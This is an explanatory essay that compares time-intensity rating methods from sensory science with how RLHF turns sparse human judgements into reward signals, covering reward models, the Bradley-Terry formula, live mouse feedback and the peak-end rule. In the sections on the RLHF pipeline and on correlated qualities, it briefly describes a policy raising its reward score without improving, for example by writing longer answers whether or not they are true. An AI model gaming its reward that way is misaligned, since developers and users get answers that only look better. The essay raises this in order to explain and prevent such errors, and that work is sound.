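# From sparse human ratings to continuous reward signals: what time-intensity methods show

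## What are time-intensity ratings, and what is a reward signal?

Time-intensity rating is a method from sensory science, the study of how people perceive food, cosmetics and other products. A person reports how strong one sensation feels from its onset to its end, and the reports form a curve. In machine learning, a reward signal is the series of numbers that an AI system receives during training and learns to increase. When those numbers come from human judgement, people judge at only a few moments, but the signal needs values at many more. Sensory scientists have worked on the same problem with time-intensity curves for decades.

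Chewing gum is a good first example because its taste lasts for minutes. In *How Sweetener Type and Aroma Concentration Shape Aroma Release and Flavour Perception*, Pedrotti, van de Laar and colleagues (2026) had six trained people chew sugar-free gum to a metronome, one chew a second, and rate its sweetness from 0 to 100. They gave ratings at 15, 30, 60, 120, 180, 300, 420 and 480 seconds, which left, for example, two minutes without a rating between the sixth and the seventh. For one of the five gums, the average ratings were 48, 56, 56, 53, 47, 35, 25 and 13, so the sweetness rose quickly, stayed fairly level for about two minutes, and then declined over several minutes.

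The other case is a choice between two chatbot answers. A user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One answer tells them that they will be fine and should practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick run-through and tells them it is okay to rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses this pair to show a difference in style. A labeller, the person who judges such pairs for an AI developer, reads both answers and marks the better one. In the simplest version, the labeller gives no score and does not indicate which sentence decided the choice.

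### The time-intensity curve

Time-intensity was the first sensory method to follow a perception through time, according to *Multi-attribute temporal descriptive methods in sensory analysis applied in food science* (Visalli and Galmarini, 2022). In its original form, panellists rate continuously by moving a cursor along a scale with a mouse or joystick, while a computer records the cursor's position. This takes some dexterity, so the *Standard Guide for Time-Intensity Evaluation of Sensory Attributes* (2013), from the international standards body ASTM, lists the ability to chew gum while steering the device as one of the skills of a good panellist. The gum study used a simpler variant, discrete time-intensity, in which panellists rate at set times, eight in this case.

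Either way, the result is a curve of intensity against time, which analysts usually reduce to a few numbers. ASTM measures time from when the product first touches the panellist. Peak intensity is the highest value on the curve, and time to peak is how long the sensation takes to reach it. Duration runs from when the panellist first notices the sensation until it disappears. The area under the curve adds up intensity over time, so a weak taste that lingers can have the same area as a strong one that fades quickly.

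An example from the guide's 2011 edition shows why one number is rarely enough. A manufacturer had two powdered lemonades, one sweetened with sucrose and the other with aspartame. Tasters had compared samples in pairs until the two drinks seemed equally sweet, but consumers still described the sweetness differently. Ten experienced panellists then used a mouse to track the sweetness on a 15-point scale. The table summarises one panellist's first session. The areas come from joining the recorded points with straight lines and are in scale points times seconds.

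| | Sucrose | Aspartame |
|---|---|---|
| Peak intensity | 8.85 | 9.10 |
| Time to peak | 8 s | 11 s |
| Duration | about 19 s | at least 54 s |
| Area under the curve | about 100 | at least 264 |

The aspartame figures are minimums because the session was limited to 60 seconds and the panellist still tasted some sweetness at the last recorded point. One person's curves would be weak evidence about sweeteners, but the analysis of all ten panellists also found the difference in the latter half of the curve, where aspartame faded more slowly. The peaks are almost the same, so the earlier judgement of "equally sweet" was reasonably accurate for the peak but not for the half minute after it.

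The summaries sometimes agree. Duizer, Bloom and Findlay (1996), in *Dual attribute time intensity measurements of sweetness and peppermint perception of chewing*, compared four gums and found that fast release of sweetness and peppermint was associated with both the highest peak and the longest duration. Whether the peak adequately represents the whole curve depends on the product, and finding out requires measuring the curve.

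A time-intensity curve also records a sensation rather than its cause. Pedrotti and colleagues tested one of their gums in a chewing machine and measured the sweetener it released. Perceived sweetness began to fall after about two minutes, but the release of sweetener, weighted by how sweet each compound is, peaked only at about three. They suggest that the panellists' senses had partly adapted, though they warn that a machine without swallowing or a natural flow of saliva imperfectly reproduces chewing in the mouth. Even so, a falling curve may reflect a change in the gum, the taster, or both.

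### From human choices to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system chooses each action using a rule called a policy, and training changes the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 at each step when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. This reward can be calculated without human ratings. Nobody can write an equally simple rule for what makes an answer to a panicking speaker helpful, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgements instead.

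First, a language model that can already follow instructions writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and labellers choose between them. Comparison suits the labellers because most people find it easier to pick the better answer than to write a good one.

Next, developers fit a reward model to the choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small addition at the end, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers adjust it until the answers people chose tend to get higher numbers than those they rejected.

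The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, answers a new batch of prompts. The reward model scores the answers, so no human needs to read them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the standard setup, the policy produces each answer word by word but receives one reward for the whole answer. Developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because the score is only a proxy for what people want and the policy can raise it without improving its answers. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert now describes it as one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

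The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives the warmer answer a score of 1.5 and the blunter one 0.5. The difference is 1, so by the formula, the probability that a labeller picks the warmer answer is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Training adjusts the model to lower its average penalty over all the comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. In this example, it is 0.31 if the labeller picked the warmer answer and 1.31 if they picked the blunter one.

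The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, so a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero, and a reward of 1.5 means nothing on its own. By contrast, a low rating in the gum study meant that the panellists tasted little sweetness, because they had learned the scale with plain water and a strong sugar solution as reference points.

The formula was used in food tasting before it was used in AI. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982), one of the two people it is named after, recalls that his interest began with statistical methods for sensory tests, where tasters tire quickly and it helps to give them only two samples at a time. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess in the late 1920s. An example in the original 1952 paper used roast pork from hogs on three diets. Two tasters each compared every pair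 of diets five times. The first taster preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the second preferred it in seven of ten. Their combined choices gave the three diets 8, 12 and 10 wins, as if neither taster had strong preferences.

The tasters disagreed, but pooling their scores hid this. A reward model that learns one set of scores from many labellers could hide their disagreement in the same way, though this is a small inference from how the model works. That problem concerns who did the judging. Time raises separate problems, which are easier to identify after distinguishing the meanings of a word that both fields use loosely.

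### Three meanings of "continuous"

A reward signal can be continuous in time, with a value at every moment of an episode. The thermostat's reward comes close, since it arrives at every step. The standard reward for a chatbot answer is a single number that arrives when the answer is complete. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest example of people giving a continuous reward. In that study, 50 people trained software agents to play simple games such as bowling and hide-and-seek. While the agent played, the trainer hovered a mouse over a window to show how well it was doing, and the program turned the mouse's position into a reward at each of the agent's decisions. The apparatus is similar to the one that tracked the lemonade, but the trainers were asked to judge how good something was, and the ASTM guide does not cover changes in liking.

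"Continuous" can also refer to the scale. In TAMER, an earlier method for training agents with live feedback, the trainer can give only −1, 0 or 1 (*Pref-GUIDE*, 2025), whereas GUIDE accepts any value from −1 to 1. A finer scale lets people express finer distinctions if they can make them. Taste researchers had the same debate seventy years ago. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) described a scoring system in which judges marked a point on a line from very poor to very good. Its inventor reported that it improved accuracy but that judges were unhappy with it. Bradley worried that when differences are small, a line can suggest more precision than the judgement has.

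Lambert reports that some early RLHF projects asked labellers to rate on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer to another, but kept only which answer they preferred when fitting the reward model. The model's scores still have many decimal places, even though it wasn't trained on fine-grained ratings. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two answers' scores represents how reliably people choose one over the other. The difference is therefore large when all the labellers slightly prefer the same answer, and zero when they split evenly, however strong their preferences are.

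In the third sense, a signal is continuous when it has a value for every possible input. A sweetness curve is not continuous in this sense, because it describes only the piece of gum that somebody chewed. A reward model can score an answer that nobody has read, and RLHF depends on this because the policy keeps producing new answers. GUIDE can also score new inputs. While the human trainer gave feedback, a second neural network learned to predict it from the agent's observations and actions. The trainer stopped after ten minutes, and the network supplied the feedback for another ten. Zhang and colleagues assume that a trainer's feedback is a fixed function of the situation and the action, but a tired or changeable trainer would violate this assumption.

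Estimating ratings for unrated moments is different from estimating them for unrated chatbot answers. Moments are ordered in time, and sweetness seldom changes abruptly during chewing, so the ratings before and after an unrated second are a reasonable guide to it. Chatbot answers have no such order, and two that differ by a single word, such as "not", can deserve opposite ratings. A method that works well between moments may therefore be of little use between answers.

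Time-intensity methods deal mainly with the first sense, values through time. They are somewhat relevant to the second, because panellists also need a scale, and barely relevant to the third. Even in the first sense, the curve is partly constructed. ASTM points out that if panellists rate a gum's sweetness only once a minute, the time to peak cannot be more precise than a minute, however smooth the line drawn through the ratings. Anyone who turns a trainer's occasional judgments into a reward for every step also has to decide how to fill the gaps between them.

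The question is which errors in building time-intensity curves also occur in reward signals. No published study seems to have applied time-intensity methods to RLHF directly, so the evidence comes from two literatures that rarely cite each other, one about tasters and one about trained systems. Applying findings about tasters to trained systems is an inference that has to be argued separately for each error.

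## How do sensory panels turn sensations into curves?

In the earliest time-intensity studies, panellists watched a clock or listened for a signal and rated the sensation at set times. *Time-Dependent Measures of Perception in Sensory Evaluation* (Hort, Kemp and Hollowood, 2017) traces the idea to a 1937 paper on sensitivity to salt. In the late 1970s, two research groups independently began using strip-chart recorders, which pull paper past a pen at a steady speed, so that panellists could draw the whole curve as they tasted. Birch and Munton replaced the pen with a dial in 1981. Somebody still had to convert each curve into numbers by hand, which was slow. Studies became more common once computers could store the ratings directly.

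Even curves recorded by computer are made of separate points. In *A study on the dynamic differences and component correlations of astringency* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten people tracked the astringency of tea, the dry, puckering feeling it leaves in the mouth, by moving a mouse along a 10-centimetre line. The software recorded a rating every two seconds. The astringency of one green tea lasted about 91 seconds on average, so a typical curve for it had roughly 45 points, compared with eight for the chewing gum in Pedrotti and colleagues' study. "Continuous" therefore mainly describes the panellist's task, which is to follow one sensation without a break, whereas in discrete time-intensity the panellist is free between ratings.

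Discrete ratings are still used mainly because panellists can rate other sensations in the time between ratings. Continuous tracking normally requires a new tasting for each sensation. Duizer and colleagues' gum panellists tracked sweetness and peppermint together, but Le Quéré and Schoumacker (2023), in *Dynamic Instrumental and Sensory Methods Used to Link Aroma Release*, point out that tracking two sensations takes careful training and still leaves out much of a food's flavour. Rating at set times also suits sensations that change slowly. Hort and colleagues give the example of fabric conditioner, whose scent panellists may follow for several days.

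Discrete methods also have drawbacks. They miss whatever happens between ratings, and according to Le Quéré and Schoumacker, they often produce noisy data and need complicated designs. In one study the two describe, panellists rated a model cheese at nine moments over about three minutes. A computer showed the sensations in random order at each moment and allowed three seconds for each rating, and panellists still had to go through the sequence several times. Such methods have remained rare. Visalli and Galmarini found 363 articles on following several sensations through time, and only 38 used a method based on rating intensity.

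Most of the others, 255 articles, used temporal dominance of sensations, a method that largely leaves out intensity. As Pineau, Schlich and colleagues (2009) describe it in *Temporal dominance of sensations*, a panellist sees a list of up to ten sensations and selects whichever is dominant, changing the selection as the tasting goes on. Panellists originally also gave an intensity score with each selection, but researchers later dropped the scores because panellists found the combined task too hard. Nguyen, Næs and Varela (2018), in *When the choice of the temporal method does make a difference*, trace the idea to the sensory scientist Ep Köster, who imagined panellists playing the melody of a product on a piano with one key for each sensation. In the finished method, panellists can select only one sensation at a time. "Dominant" usually means the sensation that catches the panellist's attention,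 which need not be the strongest, although some studies have defined it as the strongest.

### A discrete study from start to finish

Anyone who collects ratings at set times has to choose those times. In *The combined use of temporal dominance of sensations (TDS) and discrete time-intensity*, Pierguidi, Spinelli and colleagues (2021) used a dominance task to do this. They compared three versions of the Spritz, a cocktail of aperitif liquor, prosecco and soda water, that differed only in the brand of liquor. Thirteen cocktail drinkers aged 25 to 30 agreed on nine words for what they tasted: sweet, sour, bitter, astringent, herbs, rhubarb, spices, citrus and floral. The drinkers also tasted standard solutions of moderate strength so that they would use the words the same way.

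In each tasting, a panellist took 30 millilitres of cocktail, pressed a start button, swallowed after ten seconds, and kept selecting the dominant sensation until 90 seconds had passed. Each panellist tasted each cocktail four times, giving 52 records per cocktail. A sensation's dominance rate at a given moment is the share of those records in which the panellist had it selected.

The researchers then divided the 90 seconds into three equal parts. Within each part, they found the moment when each sensation's dominance rate peaked and used it as that sensation's rating time. They left out any sensation whose rate stayed below 11%, which is about what random choices among nine words would produce. Spices never reached that level, so eight sensations remained. The peaks came at different moments in different cocktails, so the rating times differed too.

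Next, the same people learned to rate intensity on a nine-point scale. During a tasting, a series of screens showed which sensations to rate and how long the panellist had, and the panellist could click to get five more seconds. The researchers counted these requests, compared the actual rating times with the planned ones, and gave extra training to anyone who was late. Training ended when all thirteen could rate every sensation at the expected time, which took two group sessions. The researchers therefore chose the times on the resulting graphs. A panellist who noticed the bitterness late could report this only by giving a different rating at the planned time.

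Each person needed 24 tastings, twelve for the dominance task and twelve for the ratings, not counting training. Tracking eight sensations one at a time, with the same four repeats of three cocktails, would have taken 96. Reducing the number of tastings matters when the product contains alcohol, and the researchers had already limited each session to keep panellists under the Italian drink-drive limit.

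Using dominance to choose the times has a drawback, because attention and intensity do not always peak together. Pierguidi and colleagues compared average intensity with peak dominance for bitterness, sweetness, citrus and herbs, and found no significant correlation for any of them. Each test had at most nine pairs of values, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Astringency shows the mismatch more clearly, because it dominated the last half minute even though panellists rated it between weak and extremely weak. Most of the other sensations had faded by then, so there was little else to notice. Early in the tasting, bitterness was relatively strong but had a fairly low dominance rate because several other sensations also drew panellists' attention.

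A dominance rate is a share of choices, so it resembles the score that a reward model learns from votes between chatbot answers. The Bradley-Terry formula also accounts for the competition, since an answer gains more from beating a high-scoring rival than a low-scoring one. But neither number measures how strongly people felt. In the astringency result from sensory research, for example, people often chose a sensation that they felt only weakly.

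The study also shows how a missing rating can turn into a low one. Where a sensation's dominance rate was too low, panellists did not rate it, and the researchers plotted it as 1, "extremely weak". Nobody rated the sweetness of the third cocktail, but on the plot it looks the same as a sweetness that panellists had rated extremely weak. A program that recorded a reward of 0 whenever a human trainer gave no feedback would make the same mistake by treating silence as a neutral judgement.

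### Training the panel

A few practice sessions for thirteen people is fairly light training by the standards of the field. ASTM advises against randomly chosen, untrained people for time-intensity work. Mao and colleagues' tea panel had ten training sessions on astringency, with alum solutions as examples of weak, medium and strong on the line. Nguyen and colleagues used a Norwegian panel of ten people who work part-time as tasters, some for more than twenty years.

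Training gives panellists a shared vocabulary and scale and makes them more consistent, but it does not make them precise. In the tea study, each panellist's curves from repeated trials had to overlap by at least 40%, so a qualified panellist's two curves for the same tea could differ over more than half their extent. This is one reason panels taste everything several times.

### When one scale has to hold two sensations

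Asking about several sensations at once saves time and can reduce a reporting error that sensory scientists call halo-dumping. For example, someone who tastes a drink with a strong fruity aroma but has only a sweetness scale may report some of the aroma as sweetness, because they have no scale for the aroma.

*Limiting response alternatives in time-intensity scaling* (Clark and Lawless, 1994) tested whether the choice of rating scales affects sweetness ratings. Panellists repeatedly rated two drinks over 90 seconds, one with sweetener and an aromatic flavouring and the other with only sweetener. Some panellists had only a sweetness scale, while others had scales for both sweetness and flavour. The flavouring raised sweetness ratings in both conditions, but more when sweetness was the only scale.

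The comparison helps separate two explanations for the higher ratings. An aroma can make a drink taste sweeter, in which case the rating is accurate, or panellists may taste the same sweetness and raise their rating because of the aroma. The part of the increase that disappears when panellists have a second scale is probably a reporting error, because the scale does not change the drink. The part that remains could be a real change in taste, or dumping that the second scale failed to prevent.

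Panellists who had used both scales in an earlier session were still prone to dumping. In one of the studies, the extra scale also lowered the sweetness ratings of plain sugar solution, which had no flavouring to report. Clark and Lawless suggest that panellists may have wrongly split one sensation between the two scales. If so, two-scale ratings can be too low, and the difference between one-scale and two-scale ratings overstates the amount of dumping.

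A labeller who compares two chatbot answers often has even less room to respond, with only one vote for answers that may differ in correctness, length and tone. Whether this leads to dumping depends on the question. If the question is which answer is better overall, tone and length are legitimate reasons to prefer one. A narrow question, such as which answer is more accurate, is more like the sweetness scale. A labeller who finds one answer much friendlier, and has no way to record that, might let it influence the vote on accuracy.

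A different problem with overall votes is that they alone cannot distinguish a pair of answers with no differences from a pair with two large differences that cancel out. Suppose a labeller values correctness and warmth equally and adds them up. If one answer earns 2 points for correctness and 0 for warmth, and the other earns 0 and 2, the totals are equal, so under the Bradley-Terry model each answer should win half the time. Two answers that were equally correct and equally warm would also split the votes evenly.

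With enough varied comparisons, a reward model can still learn how much each quality matters to the labeller, because some pairs will differ in warmth alone. It has more trouble when two qualities usually occur together. If a labeller always picks the correct answer over the incorrect one in 100 comparisons, and the correct answer is also longer in 95 of them, a model that simply preferred longer answers would agree with the labeller 95 times. During reinforcement learning, the policy could raise its score by writing more, whether or not the additions were true. More votes of the same kind would not solve this. Developers would need pairs in which the incorrect answer is longer, or separate judgements of length and correctness.

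Researchers could easily adapt Clark and Lawless's experiment to test whether separate judgements help. One group of labellers would say only which answer was more accurate. A second group would see the same pairs and also say which answer was warmer and which had the better length. If warmth influenced the accuracy votes less in the second group, the first group had probably been dumping warmth into its accuracy votes. The taste results suggest that researchers should not assume labellers who have practised with separate questions can safely return to a single one. Researchers should also include pairs that differ only in accuracy, to check that the extra questions don't lead labellers to spread that one difference across several judgements. These predictions come from taste research, and people may judge written answers differently from drinks.

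### Averaging people who disagree about time

A panel produces one curve per person per tasting, but researchers usually want one curve per product. The obvious method is to average everyone's ratings at each moment. This works well if the curves differ mainly in height, but the average can be badly misleading if they differ in timing.

Two panellists might each feel a single burst of flavour that rises steadily to 10 and falls steadily back to zero, the first from 0 to 10 seconds and the second from 10 to 20 seconds. At 5 seconds, the first panellist gives a rating of 10 and the second gives 0, so the average is 5. At 15 seconds, the ratings are reversed. The averaged curve therefore has two bursts that each peak at 5, although each panellist felt only one burst, which peaked at 10.

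To remedy this, Liu and MacFie proposed in 1990 that analysts line up the curves before averaging them. In outline, the analyst averages the panellists' peak intensities and the times at which the sensation starts, peaks, begins to fall and ends. The analyst rescales each person's curve to match these averages, then averages the intensities of the rescaled curves. In the example, the sensation starts at 5 seconds on average, peaks at 10 and ends at 15. Each curve begins to fall as soon as it peaks, so those two times are the same.

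| | First panellist | Second panellist | Simple average | Average after lining up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak intensity | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Time of peak | 5 s | 15 s | 5 s and 15 s | 10 s |
| Sensation present | 0–10 s | 10–20 s | 0–20 s | 5–15 s |
| Area under the curve | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Lining up the curves restores the single burst and its full strength. The area did not need restoring, because the area under an average curve always equals the average of the individual areas. The peak of an average curve, however, is never higher than the average of the individual peaks, and equals it only if everyone peaks at the same time. In Pedrotti and colleagues' study, the average sweetness of one gum reached 56 out of 100. If the panellists reached their highest ratings at different times, their individual peaks averaged more than 56.

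Summarising each curve before averaging can avoid the problem. Mao and colleagues recorded the peak, the time to peak, the duration, the area and the length of the plateau from each of their tea curves. In the two-person example, this method would give the correct average peak of 10, but the average time to peak would be 10 seconds, when neither panellist tasted anything.

The lined-up curve has the same weakness. It describes a typical burst of flavour, but its timing no longer matches anyone's experience. This is usually acceptable for describing a product, but it would be a serious problem for a reward signal, which has to reach the policy at the moment of the action that earned it. If a program stretched and shifted the feedback of several human trainers until their curves matched, some of the reward would move to actions that the trainers had not been judging. Shifting the feedback could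 still help if the trainers differed only in how quickly they reacted, but the program's designers would need to know that.

Dominance data can mislead in a similar way. Suppose half a panel tastes sour and then bitter, while the other half tastes them in the reverse order. The dominance rates would be 50% for both sensations throughout, which suggests a product that never changes. Visalli, Mahieu and colleagues (2020), in *Concurrent vs. retrospective temporal data collection*, warn that a panel's dominance curves may not match anyone's perception. Panellists also start and finish at different times, so researchers often rescale every tasting to the same length, which can substantially change the individual patterns.

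These differences between people are at least partly systematic, so a larger panel would not simply remove them. A 2012 study by Sudre and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that the shape of a time-intensity curve depends more on the person than on the product. Researchers call these personal shapes "signatures". Le Quéré and Schoumacker also describe panellists who tend to reproduce a stereotyped response. For example, someone may push the mouse up quickly and bring it down slowly whether they are tasting chocolate, wine or cheese.

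A rater's signature does more harm when different people rate different products than when one person rates them all, because one person's signature affects all the curves in roughly the same way and largely disappears from the differences between them. Pairwise votes on chatbot answers have a similar advantage, since one labeller judges both answers and a habit of scoring high or low cannot affect the vote. Live feedback with a mouse, as in Zhang and colleagues' GUIDE experiment, lacks this advantage. If trainers also have signatures, a reward model trained on the pooled feedback of many trainers would partly learn their individual habits. This is an inference, and a person's way of tracking a taste may not carry over to judging a game.

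### Three choices instead of a curve

Because curves are hard to collect and combine, Visalli and colleagues tested a much simpler method. They gave 129 regular eaters of dark chocolate five chocolates with 54% to 73% cocoa. In one session, the consumers did a standard dominance task, clicking on any of twelve sensations whenever it caught their attention. In the other, they tasted the chocolate without clicking, then chose from the same list what they had perceived at first, after a few moments, and at the end. The researchers called this method attack-evolution-finish, after the stages that wine tasters use. The sessions were 48 hours apart, and 68 consumers began with the dominance task and 61 with attack-evolution-finish.

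When the researchers analysed all the sensations together, both methods separated every pair of chocolates with a risk of error below 0.1%. Because both methods separated every pair, the comparison could not show which was more sensitive. Three choices were enough to distinguish these five chocolates, which may have been easy to tell apart.

The continuous task did better when sensations were analysed one at a time, which was a harder test. Over the whole tasting, it found 44 differences between pairs of chocolates, against 40 for the three-choice task. The gap was wider at the beginning (33 against 23) and in the middle (35 against 22), but narrower at the end (20 against 18). The researchers used a lenient 10% threshold, so some of these differences are probably false alarms. The continuous task also found more dominant sensations, but almost all the extra ones were chosen by less than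 15% of the panel. With twelve sensations on the list, random clicking would give each about 8%.

The continuous records were also less precise in time than they looked. About 60% of first clicks came within 8 seconds, but about 15% came after 12 seconds. Visalli and colleagues think it unlikely that people needed this long to taste anything, and suggest that the late clickers were deciding what to click or had pressed the start button before the chocolate was in their mouths. Tastings lasted 46 seconds on average with continuous clicking and 30 seconds without it. The task apparently affected how long people tasted, or at least how long they reported tasting, and nobody knows which duration is more accurate.

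The chocolate experiment changed both how finely people reported time and whether they reported during the tasting or after it. In *Concurrent vs. immediate retrospective temporal sensory data collection*, Visalli, Wakihira and Schlich (2022) kept the level of time detail constant. They sent four lemon-flavoured alcoholic drinks to Japanese consumers, who tasted them at home and ticked all the sensations that applied in each of three periods: before swallowing, just after swallowing, and in the aftertaste. One group of 96 answered during each period, and another group of 97 answered for all three as soon as they could no longer taste anything.

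The group that answered afterwards found more differences between the drinks, 34 compared with 22. Its sweetness results also followed the drinks' measured sugar content more closely. This may be because the group could concentrate on tasting, while several people in the other group complained of being rushed. But different people used each method and the researchers did not repeat the test, so chance may account for some of the gap. The groups agreed less about timing. For two of the drinks, the group that answered during the tasting reported bitterness most often just after swallowing, while the group that answered afterwards reported it most often in the aftertaste. It is uncertain whether memory caused this shift, since the group that answered afterwards reported some other sensations earlier.

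Even three periods can reveal a difference that a single judgement would miss. In the group that answered afterwards, one drink was more bitter than the others only in the aftertaste, and the difference disappeared when the researchers ignored the periods. Finer detail is useful when people want to know the timing itself. In Mao and colleagues' tea study, a single overall score and the curves both ranked green tea as the most astringent, then oolong, then black. The curves also provided timings that three word choices could not have: astringency peaked after about 9 seconds and lasted about 91 in one green tea, and peaked after about 18 seconds and lasted about 27 in one black tea.

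The value of fine detail in a reward signal probably also depends on how the signal is used. A developer comparing two game-playing agents may need only a few judgements per game, just as three choices were enough to separate the chocolates. Training an agent requires more detail, because the algorithm has to identify which actions to make more likely. A judgement of the middle third of a game narrows these down to perhaps hundreds of actions. Continuous ratings made with a mouse appear to narrow them down much further, but if trainers' delays vary as much as the chocolate eaters' first clicks did, part of that precision is false.

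## Do people judge an episode by adding up its moments?

Developers who want a reward for every action, but have only one judgement per episode, need a rule that connects the two, and the usual rule is addition. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The learning algorithm treats the choice as a comparison of two totals, each the sum of the rewards at every moment of a clip. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, use an especially simple version. They estimate a score for each clip from people's comparisons, then divide it equally among the clip's time steps, because nobody knows beforehand which steps contributed to the score. Behaviour that appears mainly in high-scoring clips therefore gets a high reward.

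In sensory research, this total corresponds to the area under a time-intensity curve. If people judged an experience by adding up its moments, their overall opinion would follow the area under a curve of how good or bad it felt. Psychologists have tested this with films, cold water and medical procedures, and found that people mostly did not judge this way.

### The peak-end rule

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) make a good argument for addition in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*. They ask readers to imagine a series of painful daily injections. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth has accepted that suffering adds up. Any extra pain, however mild, then makes an episode worse. By contrast, adding mild pain to severe pain lowers the average.

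People's judgements of an episode after it ends depend more on its most intense moment and its last one than on its total, a pattern called the peak-end rule. In a 1992 study by Varey and Kahneman, people read series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly made every five minutes by somebody in an unpleasant situation, such as listening to a loud drill. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort. The average of the highest and last ratings is 6 for the longer series and 8 for the shorter one. Across all the series, a combination of those two ratings accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgements, and duration added only 3%.

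Those people were judging numbers about somebody else, so Fredrickson and Kahneman studied people's own experiences. They showed 32 students short, plotless films, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some unpleasant (an amputation). Each film had a short version and one about three times as long. While watching, the students moved a knob to rate how they felt from −7 to +7. After each film, they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line.

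The short pleasant films lasted 37 seconds on average and scored 50 out of 100. The long ones lasted 111 seconds and scored 53, a difference that could easily be chance. Boredom explains part of this. When a film of a puppy playing with a flower ended after 33 seconds, the average live rating was 1.7, but by the end of the 100-second version it had dropped just below zero. Even so, live ratings of most of the long films stayed well above zero, so their totals were almost certainly much larger than the short films'. However, the students may have taken the question to be about how pleasant a film was, rather than how much pleasure it had given them altogether.

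A choice between two experiences avoids that ambiguity. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students put the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15°C. Average discomfort was 8.3 on a scale from 0 to 14 when the warming began and then fell by 2.7 points, so the extra time was still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Repeating the shorter one would have minimised their pain, but 22 of the 32 chose the longer.

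The rule also helps explain the exceptions. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, so both trials had about the same peak and the same end. Five of them chose the longer trial and six chose the shorter one. Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little influence on their choice.

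In a related study, patients having a colonoscopy reported their discomfort every minute. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on how patients judged them afterwards. Discomfort at the worst and last moments predicted those judgements well.

Kahneman and colleagues allowed for influences besides the peak and end. They expected duration to matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people anticipate, and they cited evidence that people also respond to how quickly things improve or get worse. Whether people treat a moment as an end also depends on what they believe. In a 1991 study by Fredrickson, students talked with a new acquaintance for several hours. Those who thought the relationship would end that day judged it largely by how they had felt in the last conversation, which had no such influence on those who expected to meet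 again. Similarly, viewers may not treat the last frame of a clip as an ending if the clip was cut from the middle of an agent's episode.

### Live ratings compared with later judgements

The most direct way to test the rule is to collect both kinds of rating from the same people. Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding the relationship between retrospective soundscape attributes and continuous pleasantness and eventfulness*, using 30-second recordings of 18 London streets. Each of 33 listeners heard every street three times, once with a still image, once with a video from a fixed position and once with a video of someone walking. While listening, they moved a cursor to show how pleasant and eventful the street seemed, and a computer recorded its position eight times a second. Afterwards they rated the recording on eight words, such as "calm" and "annoying", and a standard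 formula converted these ratings into overall scores for pleasantness and eventfulness.

The researchers then compared the overall scores with four averages of the live record. The errors below are in standard deviations and combine pleasantness and eventfulness. Always guessing the average overall score would give an error of about 1.41.

| Part of the live record | Error against the overall score |
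|---|---|
| Whole 30 seconds | 0.902 |
| First 10 seconds | 1.032 |
| Middle 10 seconds | 0.940 |
| Last 10 seconds | 0.932 |

The average of the whole recording came closest. Its error was only about 3% lower than that of the last ten seconds, but about 13% lower than that of the first ten.

This result is only weak evidence against the peak-end rule. None of the four averages measured the peak separately, and a street recording may not have much of one. The average of the whole record also uses three times as many ratings as the others, so random cursor movements cancel out better. That would reduce its error even if listeners remembered the ending best. The result also doesn't show that people add up the moments, because every recording lasted 30 seconds and a total would therefore rank them the same way as an average.

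Earlier sound studies reviewed by Hou and colleagues had mixed results. For three-minute simulated walks through a city, Aumond and colleagues (2017) found that the average of the live pleasantness ratings was the main influence on the overall judgement. The ending and the trend also mattered when the researchers had arranged the sequence of sounds, but not in natural recordings. Steffens and colleagues (2017) studied sounds in people's daily lives over a longer period and found that later judgements were related to the average, the peak, the trend and people's mood when they looked back. The peak-end rule is probably best understood as extra weight on certain moments, in an amount that varies with the episode.

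Even the best of the four averages often disagreed with the later judgement. In 30% of the trials, the two differed on whether a street was pleasant or unpleasant, eventful or uneventful, or both, though some of these trials were near the border between categories. Memory may explain some of the disagreement, but part of it came from how the standard formula combined the eight words. When the researchers replaced that formula with weights estimated from their own data, the error fell by about 5%.

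Memory and method are also hard to separate in studies of emotion. In *Comparing Continuous and Retrospective Emotion Ratings in Remote VR Study* (Warsinke, Spang et al., 2024), 20 people watched one-minute videos in a virtual-reality headset, rating some every ten seconds and others only at the end. On a scale from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant), exciting pleasant videos averaged 5.0 live and 6.3 afterwards, while calm unpleasant videos averaged 4.7 live and 3.5 afterwards. The later ratings were more extreme in both directions, as they would be if people remembered the peak. But people gave live ratings by pointing at a two-dimensional grid and later ratings by choosing from a row of nine options, which could also have caused the difference.

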